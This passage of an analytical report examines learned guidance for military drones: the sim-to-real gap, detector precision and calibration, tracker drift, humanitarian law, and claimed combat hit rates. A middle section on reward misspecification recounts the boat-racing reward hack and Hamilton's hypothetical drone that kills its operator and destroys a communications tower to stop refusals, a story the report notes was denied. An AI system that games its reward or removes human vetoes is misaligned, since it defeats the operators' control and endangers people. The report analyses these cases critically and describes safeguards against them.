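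Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could take over, but the Air Force said they did not need to during the dogfights. Other onboard safeguards, known as run-time assurance, could disconnect the agent if it approached certain limits. The programme's published results concern whether a learned controller could fly close to another aircraft while obeying the safety rules of combat training. DARPA did not release how many fights the agent won, so outsiders can't tell whether the skill it showed in simulation carried over to real flight.

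Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested combat at longer range with a Gripen E. The agent Centaur flew three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a pilot aboard. In the last flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies varied the starting distances, speeds and angles of approach, and in some runs they withheld data from ground control. Centaur recommended when to fire, but the aircraft launched no live missiles.

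Helsing and Saab described the tests as successful but did not publish how many wins Centaur had, how often it made bad recommendations or how often the pilot intervened. Their announcement is good evidence that an RL-trained agent can control a modern fighter through a planned exercise, but it does not show how Centaur compares with an experienced pilot.

### Why a simulated success may not transfer

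A policy that flies well in simulation often flies worse in a real aircraft, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two main causes: the simulated drone doesn't respond to commands exactly as the real one does, and in flight the policy has to rely on an imperfect estimate of the drone's position and speed. Training can widen the gap, because maximizing reward may make the policy depend on a detail of the simulator that doesn't exist in reality.

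Swift's developers reduced the gap by correcting the simulator with real data. They flew the drone around the course while motion-tracking cameras recorded its exact position, then compared the recordings with the onboard estimates and the predicted movements. They added the typical errors to the simulation and trained the policy further.

This method requires measurement equipment around the course. A racing system described in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena with such equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The opponents differed, so the results don't show how much the lack of equipment reduced performance.

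Domain randomisation deals with the gap between simulation and reality without an exact simulator. The policy practises with thousands of simulated drones, each with different motors, drag and response times. It can't rely on any single set of values, so it has to learn to fly in a way that works across the whole range. Bahnam and colleagues varied most of their drone's physical properties by 40 to 50 percent for most of their policies. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the basic model by more than 30 percent, but the drone remained stable.

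Training with wider variation may make a policy slower. The slowest of the Delft policies trained with somewhat more variation than the fastest, though their rewards also differed. One of the slower policies was the most reliable, succeeding in 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures were related to development work or hardware. The policy that won the main time trial succeeded in five of seven flights.

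The randomised simulator predicted real lap times well but was much worse at predicting crashes. All the Delft policies succeeded in roughly 90 percent of simulated flights, because the simulator did not properly reproduce the position errors that came from the camera. The same problem appears in the example of the two racing lines, where an error in the crash rate leads training to choose the wrong line. For anyone judging a weapon on simulated results, the crash rate is probably more important than the lap time, but it is also less reliable.

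Marquis and colleagues trained one policy to fly a small simulated aeroplane and a second, adversarial policy to change its aerodynamics. Within limits set from flight data, the adversary made whatever changes most disrupted the first policy. A controller trained this way handled unfamiliar aerodynamics better than one trained with random changes. Both training and testing took place in simulation, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real aeroplane.

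### Failures that training did not include

An actuator is a motor that moves a control surface, such as the rudder. If one fails, the aircraft responds differently to every command. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) tested control policies on a kind of failure that had not occurred in training. During training, a simulated aeroplane's rudder or one of its ailerons, which roll the aircraft, sometimes stuck at a fixed angle. In the tests, a surface could also jump between angles for up to ten seconds.

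The study compared a plain policy, which received a description of the failure as an extra input, with adaptive policies, in which a second network used the description to adjust the policy network's internal workings. The table shows the largest distance from the intended path in any of the rudder tests.

| Policy | Rudder stuck at one angle | Rudder jumping between angles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 m | 160 m |
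| Best adaptive policy, first design | 21 m | 27 m |
| Best adaptive policy, second design | 22 m | 30 m |

Learning to fly with a stuck rudder did not prepare the plain policy for a moving one. It handled similar aileron failures much better, possibly because training had included twice as many of them. The policy would have looked acceptable in tests limited to stuck surfaces.

Better design can extend an adaptive policy's competence beyond its training, but the benefit was unreliable. A mid-sized version of the second design strayed more than 150 metres, although a smaller and a larger version both worked well. Marquis and Farhood had no rule that would have predicted this. They also assumed that sensors would identify the failed surface and measure its angle for the controller, and the policies have not yet been tested in flight.

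Practising with a failure doesn't always help either. Lamenza and colleagues trained teams of simulated drones, some of which permanently lost members during a mission. The remaining drones still worked effectively, but policies that had practised with such losses did not consistently do better than policies that had only practised with teams of different sizes. This is probably because a team of six that loses one drone looks much like a team of five, which the policy has already practised with. A jumping rudder doesn't resemble a stuck one in this way. The simulated drones could also change direction instantly and communicate without faults, which made the task easier than a real one.

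Some of the worst failures begin outside the policy. The Delft drone turned so hard that its accelerometer reached the limit of its range, and the false readings caused several crashes. Bahnam and colleagues added a conventional rule that replaced the sensor's reading with the prediction of a physical model of the drone when the two differed too much. The next three flights succeeded, but that is too few to establish a success rate. A loose camera cable also corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images in ten flights, two of which ended in crashes.

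The Delft team found these faults by examining flight records and repairing the drone between attempts. Al Shehhi described the same experience at the 2026 race, saying "you only discover the problems after the flight". The makers of a one-way strike drone have less to examine because the aircraft destroys itself, and if jamming has cut its radio link, it may send back no record of what went wrong.

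### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Even in a perfect simulator, a policy can learn the wrong behavior if the reward doesn't express what the designers want, a problem called reward misspecification. OpenAI researchers described a well-known case in 2016. They had trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and further training would only have made it better at circling. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players.

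The problem also occurs in flight controllers, in a milder form. Marquis and colleagues report that an RL policy rewarded only for accuracy will often swing the controls between extremes, which wears out the actuators and works less well in practice than in simulation. They added a penalty for sudden changes. Bahnam and colleagues had to penalise their policy for pointing the camera away from the gates. Swift was rewarded for speed around the course, although the aim was to win the race, and a slower lap can be enough to win.

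A high score can't reveal an error in the reward, because the score is calculated from that same reward. People have to watch what the policy does and compare it with what they wanted. This comparison is easier in racing than in war, because a program can count the gates a drone has passed, but no simple number captures whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

The best-known military example is a thought experiment that news outlets reported as a real test. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. A human operator could forbid an attack. According to Hamilton, the drone attacked the operator, whose refusals were costing it points. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried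 the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any military system has behaved, but it correctly illustrates a possible consequence of the mathematics. If a policy is rewarded only for destroying targets, every refusal lowers its expected total reward, and training will favour any available action that prevents refusals. Penalties are an unreliable remedy, as the second half of the story illustrates, because each one covers only the behaviour that its designers have thought of.

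A policy could learn such behaviour only if the simulation included the operator or the tower as something the drone could destroy, and if destroying it let the drone attack without permission. The policy would also have to try this often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it. A policy with fixed weights does not search for new ways to earn points once it is in service. Designers can also keep the operator's consent out of the reward by having separate software block the release of a weapon until a person approves it, so that the weapon stays locked if the link fails.

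## Recognising and following a target with trained vision models

Once a drone reaches the right area, it can use a detector to find possible targets and a tracker to follow one of them from image to image. If an operator has to confirm the target before tracking begins, they can reject a wrong detection, but without that check the error can lead directly to an attack.

### What the boxes and scores mean

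To prepare a detector's training images, people draw a box around every object of interest and give it a class. Training then reduces three kinds of error: boxes in the wrong place, boxes with the wrong class, and boxes where people drew none. An object that nobody labelled counts as background, so the detector learns to ignore it. Experts told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling footage can be one of the most expensive parts of the work.

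A detector also learns the assumptions of the people who label its training images. If they label every man with a rifle as a soldier, the detector will tend to label armed policemen and hunters as soldiers too. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list data processing among the main sources of bias in military AI, and the misidentification of people and objects among the consequences of that bias.

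A detector usually produces about a thousand candidate boxes for each image, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). The software discards candidates whose confidence score is below a chosen threshold and removes duplicates around the same object. If a remaining box scores 0.9 for "truck", the score measures how strongly the network associates that patch of the image with the trucks in its training data, which is not necessarily the probability that the object is a truck.

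Raising the threshold removes wrong boxes but also some correct ones. According to Montoya and colleagues, developers usually pick the value that gives the best average accuracy on test images. That average does not reflect whether it is worse to miss a tank or to attack a bus.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags as targets.

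In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures taken from cars and tested them on similar pictures. A detector's box counted as correct if it had the right class and overlapped the hand-drawn box closely enough. The table shows the results for the most accurate of the five.

| Class | Labelled examples in training | Precision | Recall |
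|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 85% | 76% |
| Person | 16,784 | 75% | 55% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 67% | 59% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 67% | 57% |

Even in good light, a third of the truck alerts were wrong and the detector missed four trucks in ten. Cars had the most training examples and the best results. People had more than twice as many examples as trucks, but the detector found a smaller share of the people than of the trucks, probably because a person takes up less of the picture. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target covers only a few pixels. Another detector in the same study found 81 percent of the cars, but more than half of its car alerts were wrong.

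It is unclear how detectors compare with people in combat. CSIS says AI recognition finds targets, including some under camouflage, faster and more accurately than human operators. But an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Neither account gives figures for recall or false alarms.

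A published precision figure is also hard to carry over to another place, because precision depends on how common the targets are. Suppose that a drone searches a district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its detector finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990. That gives 9 correct alerts and about 20 false alarms, so the precision is

9 / (9 + 20) = 0.31.

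More than two-thirds of the alerts are for civilian vehicles, although the detector correctly classifies 98 percent of the civilian vehicles it examines. The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects. The next table changes only the base rate.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
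| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

A detector might have a precision of 98 percent when tested on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. On a road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, even if it flagged all 10, it could flag no more than one of the 990 civilian vehicles and still have a precision of at least 90 percent.

Requiring an alert in two separate images would cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.04 percent and raise precision to about 95 percent if errors in the two images were independent. They are usually related, because the next image tends to show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, and whatever made a harvester look like a tank is still there. A view from another side or with another kind of sensor would help more.

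A single error figure can also mean little without the base rate. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for a Ukrainian network of microphones used to detect drones and missiles, but does not say what it is a percentage of. If 1.6 percent of the alerts are wrong, the network is very reliable. But if the network raises an alert for 1.6 percent of harmless sounds, and picks up 1,000 of them for every drone, it produces 16 false alarms per drone.

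### What a score of 90 percent is worth

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 should be labelled correctly. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, reports that calibration often fails in such conditions. The scores may become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes and between large and small objects.

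Researchers commonly measure calibration by sorting detections into groups with similar scores. In each group they compare the average score with the share of detections that were correct, then average the differences:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |share correctₘ − average scoreₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of detections in group m and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of zero.

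Mahin and colleagues found large differences in calibration between detectors. Three detectors from one family had calibration errors of about 0.02 or less in every kind of weather. A fourth had an error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, and a fifth had 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. The three best-calibrated detectors still lost more than half of their average accuracy at night, so good calibration did not ensure accurate detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier tests in fog, where correcting the scores improved their calibration but did not stop the detector from placing boxes less accurately.

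A small calibration error can also hide a large error among high-scoring boxes, because the formula gives more weight to larger groups. Suppose 95 percent of a detector's boxes have low scores and are perfectly calibrated, while the other 5 percent have scores of 0.9 but are right only half the time. The calibration error is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, about the same as for the best detectors in the study. But a weapon would act only on the high-scoring boxes, and half of those would be wrong. The published averages don't show whether this happened, so a buyer would need separate figures for high scores.

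Calibration depends on the base rate too. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on pictures in which half of the vehicles are military. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. On the road with 10 military vehicles in 1,000, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the same score from the same network means odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8 percent chance that the vehicle is military.

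Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. He showed pictures of combat vehicles with a percentage above each, up to 90 for some of the closer ones, which appear to be confidence scores. To support a claim about accuracy, the company would have to test the model on footage that includes civilian traffic and count how often vehicles with such scores were correctly identified.

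### Why unfamiliar objects can score high

Many networks turn their raw results into scores with a formula called softmax. If the raw result for class i is zᵢ, its score is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

and the scores of all the classes add up to 1. Suppose that a network knows only tanks, trucks and troop carriers, and that a picture of a combine harvester produces raw results of 6, 2 and 1. The score for "tank" is 0.98. This means only that "tank" fits the picture much better than the other two classes do. The harvester may be a poor match for all three.

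Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured the problem with photographs of aircraft. They trained a classifier on 50 types and then showed it 50 others. When an unfamiliar aircraft scored 0.9 or more, an ordinary confidence test accepted it as a known type 87 percent of the time. One of the known types was the C-47, a military transport based on a civilian airliner, which shows how similar military and civilian aircraft can look.

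A more capable network made this worse. It correctly named and accepted 50 percent of the known aircraft, up from 10 percent with an older network, but the acceptance rate for high-scoring unfamiliar aircraft rose from 48 to 87 percent. Chen and colleagues then added checks on whether an aircraft really resembled the known examples of its supposed type. These cut the rate to 7 percent, but the system also rejected 70 percent of the aircraft it had been trained on. A weapon using these checks would make far fewer wrong attacks but would also pass over most real targets.

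Detectors have some protection that these classifiers lack, because they can treat an unfamiliar object as background. Montoya and colleagues found that this works best for objects that look nothing like the training classes. Detectors trained on road scenes marked nothing in up to 59 percent of pictures of other subjects. Objects that resembled a known class, as a fox resembles a dog, were more often mistaken for it. On a battlefield, a detector would therefore be more likely to ignore a cow than a bulldozer, and the riskiest errors would involve civilian vehicles that look military.

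A network's confidence is also a poor warning that conditions have changed. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a vision network on inputs that included darkened and blurred images. The usual measures of the network's confidence scored at most 0.543 at telling altered inputs from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate model that had learned what normal inputs look like did much better.

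### An object's type does not settle whether it is a lawful target

An attack can be unlawful even when the detector has identified the object correctly. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they stop fighting and do not try to escape. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian company's software recognises classes including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. A wounded infantryman still fits the class "infantry", and a truck that an army has sold to a farmer looks much like one still in service.

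The ban on excessive civilian harm means that attackers must also consider people near the target. If a detector marks nobody around a tank, that is only weak evidence that nobody is there. The best detector in the tests by Mahin and colleagues missed 45 percent of labelled people in clear daylight, and no camera can show who is inside a building. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes a more basic problem, which is that ordinary detectors score the objects they find but give no probability that an area is empty. Even a perfect count would not show whether the expected harm was excessive, because that also depends on what the attack would achieve.

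*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics exaggerate these difficulties. In a war between regular armies, recognising a tank or a fighter jet is usually enough to establish that it is a military target. A soldier who wants to surrender has to make that clear, for example by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, and machines can recognise such gestures. The law also judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot doesn't have to notice wounds that an infantryman in the trench would see. The article accepts that an autonomous anti-tank weapon might hit civilian construction machinery, but argues that this makes some uses of the weapon unlawful, not the weapon itself.

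This argument is convincing for tanks at a front line that civilians have left, where the type of object is nearly enough to decide the legal question and the base rate is high. It is much weaker for trucks on a public road, where neither is true, and it is also weaker for people. A machine can recognise raised hands in some images, but the article gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the machine would miss them from above, in smoke or at night. How much this matters may depend on whether the machine is compared with an artillery shell, which nobody expects to accept a surrender, or with a soldier, who is expected to. *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, a philosophical paper on surrender, connects the issue to whether an autonomous system is better understood as a weapon or as a platform that carries weapons.

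The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also starts from how commanders use a weapon. It maintains that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks. An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. ICRC (2026) adds that the user therefore can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike.

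Both sides leave the legal judgement to commanders, but they disagree about whether a commander can make it well enough before launch. Past practice offers some support for cautious use. According to the 2025 paper, militaries have generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present and almost always with a person supervising. Those conditions keep the base rate high and make an object's type a good guide to its legal status. A drone that searches for trucks behind the front has neither advantage.

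### Following a target that a person has chosen

When an operator has already chosen the target, the software only has to find the same object in the next image, without identifying what it is. A tracker starts with a box around the target and turns that patch of the image into a numerical description of its appearance. In the next image, it compares the description with patches near the last position and moves the box to the best match. Many trackers also keep updating the description, because a truck looks different after it turns a corner.

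Updating the description can lead the tracker to the wrong object. If the truck passes behind a tree, the tracker may adapt to the tree or to a similar truck nearby. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) reports that its tracker sometimes chose a wrong object while the target was hidden, but could recover when the target reappeared. The study suggests that a tracker should detect when its view is blocked and stop adapting until the view clears.

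Other studies report similar failures. In *Latent Spectral Prompting for Multimodal Hyperspectral Object Tracking* (2026), the tracker's box tended to shift towards a look-alike that touched or passed in front of the target, especially a larger one. After the target had been hidden for a long time, the tracker either froze at the last known position or drifted to a similar object nearby. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker designed to resist look-alikes, but it lost a white rabbit against an avalanche. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), which used cameras on drones to follow other drones, reports some "incorrect but visually plausible" results. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how often trackers fail.

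A low error rate per image can still add up over an approach. If a tracker examines 20 images a second for 10 seconds and has a 0.1 percent chance of switching to another object in each image, the chance of at least one switch is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18.

Errors tend to cluster when something hides the target or a similar object passes close by. The risk would therefore be lower than this figure indicates for an approach across an empty field and higher for one through traffic.

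A weapon that loses its target will usually miss, and the harm depends on where it comes down. A tracker that switches targets will usually settle on a nearby object that looks like the original. In a military column, that is probably another military vehicle. On a public road, it may be a civilian truck, and the result is as bad as if a detector had chosen the truck. But a detector searching a whole district could mistake any of 1,000 vehicles for a target, while a tracker can normally switch only to the few objects near the one a person picked.

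A tracker also can't correct an operator who selects the wrong target. If the operator draws the box around a bus instead of a tank, the tracker will follow the bus.

The legal definitions distinguish following a target from choosing one. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The distinction becomes less clear when developers try to fix the tracker's main weakness, its failures after a long interruption. *Latent Spectral Prompting for Multimodal Hyperspectral Object Tracking* attributes these failures to the lack of any means of finding the target again. Adding a detector to search for the target would make the weapon less likely to miss, but after an interruption, software would decide which of several similar vehicles the operator had chosen.

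## The view that learned guidance is already more reliable than remote control

People who favour learned guidance can accept that a tracker sometimes drifts to the wrong truck, because they compare it with how often a human pilot would have hit the right one in the same conditions. Ukrainian developers and drone units make this argument, as do companies that sell the software and officials who want to field it sooner. Their best evidence concerns terminal guidance, where a person has already picked the target.

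### The pilot as the standard

Most small strike drones are hard to fly because the pilot controls tilt, turn and power by hand. According to CSIS, a vehicle crossing the drone's path forces constant corrections, and one driving towards it leaves little time to make them. Pilots also have to deal with bad weather and video lag, while the enemy may be hunting for them.

Jamming often disrupts remote control during the final approach, when it matters most. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, and its pilot may see nothing during that time. Software that locked onto the target before the drone came within the jammer's range can keep steering.

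Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* makes this case, drawing on an interview with Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the March 2025 CSIS paper. The software she describes flies the drone for only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Without it, according to the article, the approach depends on a remote pilot who may be "too tired, shaking with fear, or just poorly trained".

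Learned guidance also reduces the need for experienced pilots. Soldiers usually learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day, according to CSIS. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, wants the pilot only to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would then drop a bomb and fly home in radio silence. CSIS reports that a computer can time such a drop far more precisely than a person, but the company was still testing the function in a laboratory.

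Officials also argue that if crews are now using something worse, every month spent perfecting the software prolongs their use of it. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the general point in a September 2026 speech, reported in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026): "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that his ministry was expanding "solutions that have already proven effective under combat conditions". According to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed type UAVs*, he was referring to drones that intercept other drones, so his remark supports the argument less strongly for strikes on the ground.

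Comparing learned guidance with a pilot whose radio link is jammed is fair only where the pilot would have to rely on such a link. Both armies also fly drones that pilots control through a thin trailing optical fibre, which can't be jammed. Software that outperforms a pilot on a jammed radio link might not outperform one using fibre.

### What the combat hit rates measure

Supporters most often cite a figure from the CSIS paper, which reports that "autonomous navigation" makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. The phrase here mainly means terminal guidance, not map matching. Success rates rose from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The paper also gives separate rates by pilot skill. If each launch has the same chance of success, the average number of launches per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate.

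| Who steers the final approach | Reported success rate | Launches per hit | Misses per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots on most missions | 10–15% | 7–10 | 6–9 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| Terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | 0.3–0.4 |

Terminal guidance is about five to eight times as successful as most pilots in the table, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful as the highly skilled ones. The first comparison matters more to an army that has lost many of its best pilots.

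Bondar's figures come from interviews, not from a published log of flights. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the rates of 10 to 20 and 70 to 80 percent were correct. Their agreement is useful evidence, since crews notice whether a new module works. But the interviewees may have been repeating a widely shared estimate, and some of the companies sell the modules.

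CSIS also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly follow from the hit rates, so they are not separate confirmation. A 12 percent rate means about eight launches per hit, and a 75 percent rate means between one and two.

It is also unclear when the count begins, because CSIS gives the pilots' rates per mission and the higher rate per "target engagement" without defining either term. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 to jamming, faults or gunfire before anyone can see the target. If terminal guidance then hits with 45 of the remaining 60, the success rate is 75 percent counted from lock-on but 45 percent counted from launch. If 70 to 80 percent of all launches succeeded, no more than 20 to 30 percent could have failed for any reason, including being shot down on the way.

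CSIS also does not show that AI-guided and manually guided drones attacked similar targets. AI-guided drones were scarce in 2024, and commanders may have given them to good crews or saved them for targets that suited the software. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery. If pilots using manual guidance more often attacked motorcycles or single soldiers, the difference in targets would explain part of the gap.

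The two groups may also have counted hits differently. Crews expect the software to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. A skilled pilot with a clear picture can aim for that point. Counting destroyed tanks instead of hits might therefore narrow the gap.

The advantage is probably still real, although the exact multiple is much less certain. Terminal guidance removes a known cause of failure at the moment when it does the most damage, and modest differences in targets or crews would not easily explain such a wide reported gap.

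A buyer may not need to know exactly how many times higher the hit rate is with learned guidance. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. If it adds $100 to the price of a $500 drone, it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 15 to 18 percent. A force can therefore be right to buy it even if CSIS's figures are far too high, which may help explain why nobody has published a careful comparison.

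People can also read too much into these figures. Breaking Defense reports Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, and suggests that this could increase killing power twelve-fold. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, total hits rise by a factor of 2.5, so a twelve-fold increase would also require almost five times as many drones.

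Shield AI, an American company, reports a similar success rate. Its president, Ryan Tseng, said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. Shield AI sells the software, and its figure would need the same checks on targets, conditions and lost drones before anyone could compare it with a pilot's rate.

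### Ukraine's trial and the Hornet

Ukraine has since tested guidance modules from seven companies under fixed rules, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in September 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended all six products for purchase.

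The trial has a clear but small sample size. If every company used all three attempts, there were 21 flights and between 12 and 19 hits, or 57 to 90 percent. This is consistent with CSIS's 70 to 80 percent, but also with a considerably lower rate, since a module that hits half the time would have a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

No pilots flew the same course for comparison, and the ministry does not mention jamming, decoys or other vehicles near the target. The trial is good evidence that several companies can make a drone hit a moving vehicle without a pilot's help, but it does not show how much better these drones are than piloted ones in combat.

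The ministry also says that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This is a count of hits, which can rise while reliability falls. If 200 launches produced 100 hits in one month and 4,000 launches produced 1,000 hits in a later month, hits would have increased tenfold while the hit rate fell from 50 to 25 percent.

The defence source quoted by Rozouvan on the Hornet also gave no number of hits, misses or strikes on the wrong object. Ukraine reportedly launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and the source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The software comes from the weapon's American maker, Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded under another name.

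Heavy use is still some evidence that the weapon works. An army at war has little reason to keep launching a drone that usually fails, unless it is very cheap or nothing better is available. Use on this scale is also evidence that AI guidance is no longer just a laboratory project.

The Hornet is weaker evidence that a drone can do without a radio link. On ChinaTalk's podcast *WarTalk*, the military analyst Michael Kofman says that Ukraine's medium-range strike drones, including Hornets, use Starshield, a satellite network run by SpaceX under government contracts. According to the programme, these drones were grounded when someone slowed the network. If the link had been only a convenience, crews could have kept launching, so the software had not replaced it. Crews may have needed the link to find targets, to supervise the attack or for another purpose.

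A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass claimed that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia follow programmed routes, while people still control some of those sent against high-value targets. Rozouvan also reports this statement, but the source is anonymous and is on the opposing side. If the claim is true, Ukraine still uses pilots for some of the attacks in which a miss would matter most.

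### Whether fewer shots mean less harm

Supporters also argue that accurate weapons spare civilians. At a hit rate of 15 percent, a unit launches 20 armed drones on average to get three hits, and the other 17 come down somewhere else. At 75 percent, it launches four and only one misses. Near a town, that could greatly reduce accidental damage.

This reasoning covers only misses, but a drone can also fail by accurately hitting the wrong vehicle. Suppose that 100 launches by pilots produce 15 correct hits and 1 strike on a civilian vehicle, while 100 launches with learned guidance produce 75 correct hits and 3 such strikes. The guided drones hit one civilian vehicle for every 25 targets, against one for every 15 with pilots, so they are safer per target hit. But if the army launches the same number of drones, they hit three times as many civilian vehicles.

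Nobody has published figures comparing the unintended harm caused by learned guidance and remote control. CSIS mentions that developers try to limit unintended damage in towns, where sensors, software and trained operators can all make errors, but it does not count wrong strikes by either method. The claim that learned guidance causes less unintended harm is therefore a reasonable inference from the hit rates, not a finding. It is most plausible where an operator has confirmed the target and the tracker has little else nearby to switch to.

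### Two demonstrations without a pilot's choice

Some developers say software can also take over target selection. The Swedish demonstration of January 2026, in which a drone chose and bombed an armoured vehicle, is a clear public example. The Uppsala company Scaleout Systems supplied the software, and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors ran the programme.

TechRadar reported that people had drawn the map and set the mission's limits in advance. The organisers of a test also control what is on the range, so the software doesn't have to pick one military vehicle out of hundreds of civilian ones. The software ran on board, so the drone could in principle have attacked without its radio link, but the test did not cut the link. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its release about the event.

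The American start-up Scout AI gave more of the planning to software. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in central California that began when someone entered a command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters made a plan and passed parts of it to models with about 10 billion parameters each on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones. One flew to the target, an unarmed truck, and detonated on impact, with no human intervention during the attack.

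Scout AI has retrained large models, similar to those behind chatbots, for military planning and perception. Its technology chief says the software follows defined rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that the United States needs such experiments to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify whether these models behave reliably. The company expected to need at least another year of development.

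Each demonstration shows a capability, meaning that the system can do the task at least once. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, and a single success says very little about it. A system that works only 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

If a company shows only its best attempt, viewers can't tell whether its system nearly always works or often fails. Neither TechRadar nor Jacobs reports how many rehearsals or failures there were. The two demonstrations also didn't compare the software with a pilot, so they add little support for the claim that it is already more reliable than one.

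### Letting combat decide what to buy

The Pentagon plans to change how it buys weapons so that it can field them faster. In his September speech, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it. Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. They plan to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together for quick rounds of testing and changes, and to move spending decisions closer to front-line units.

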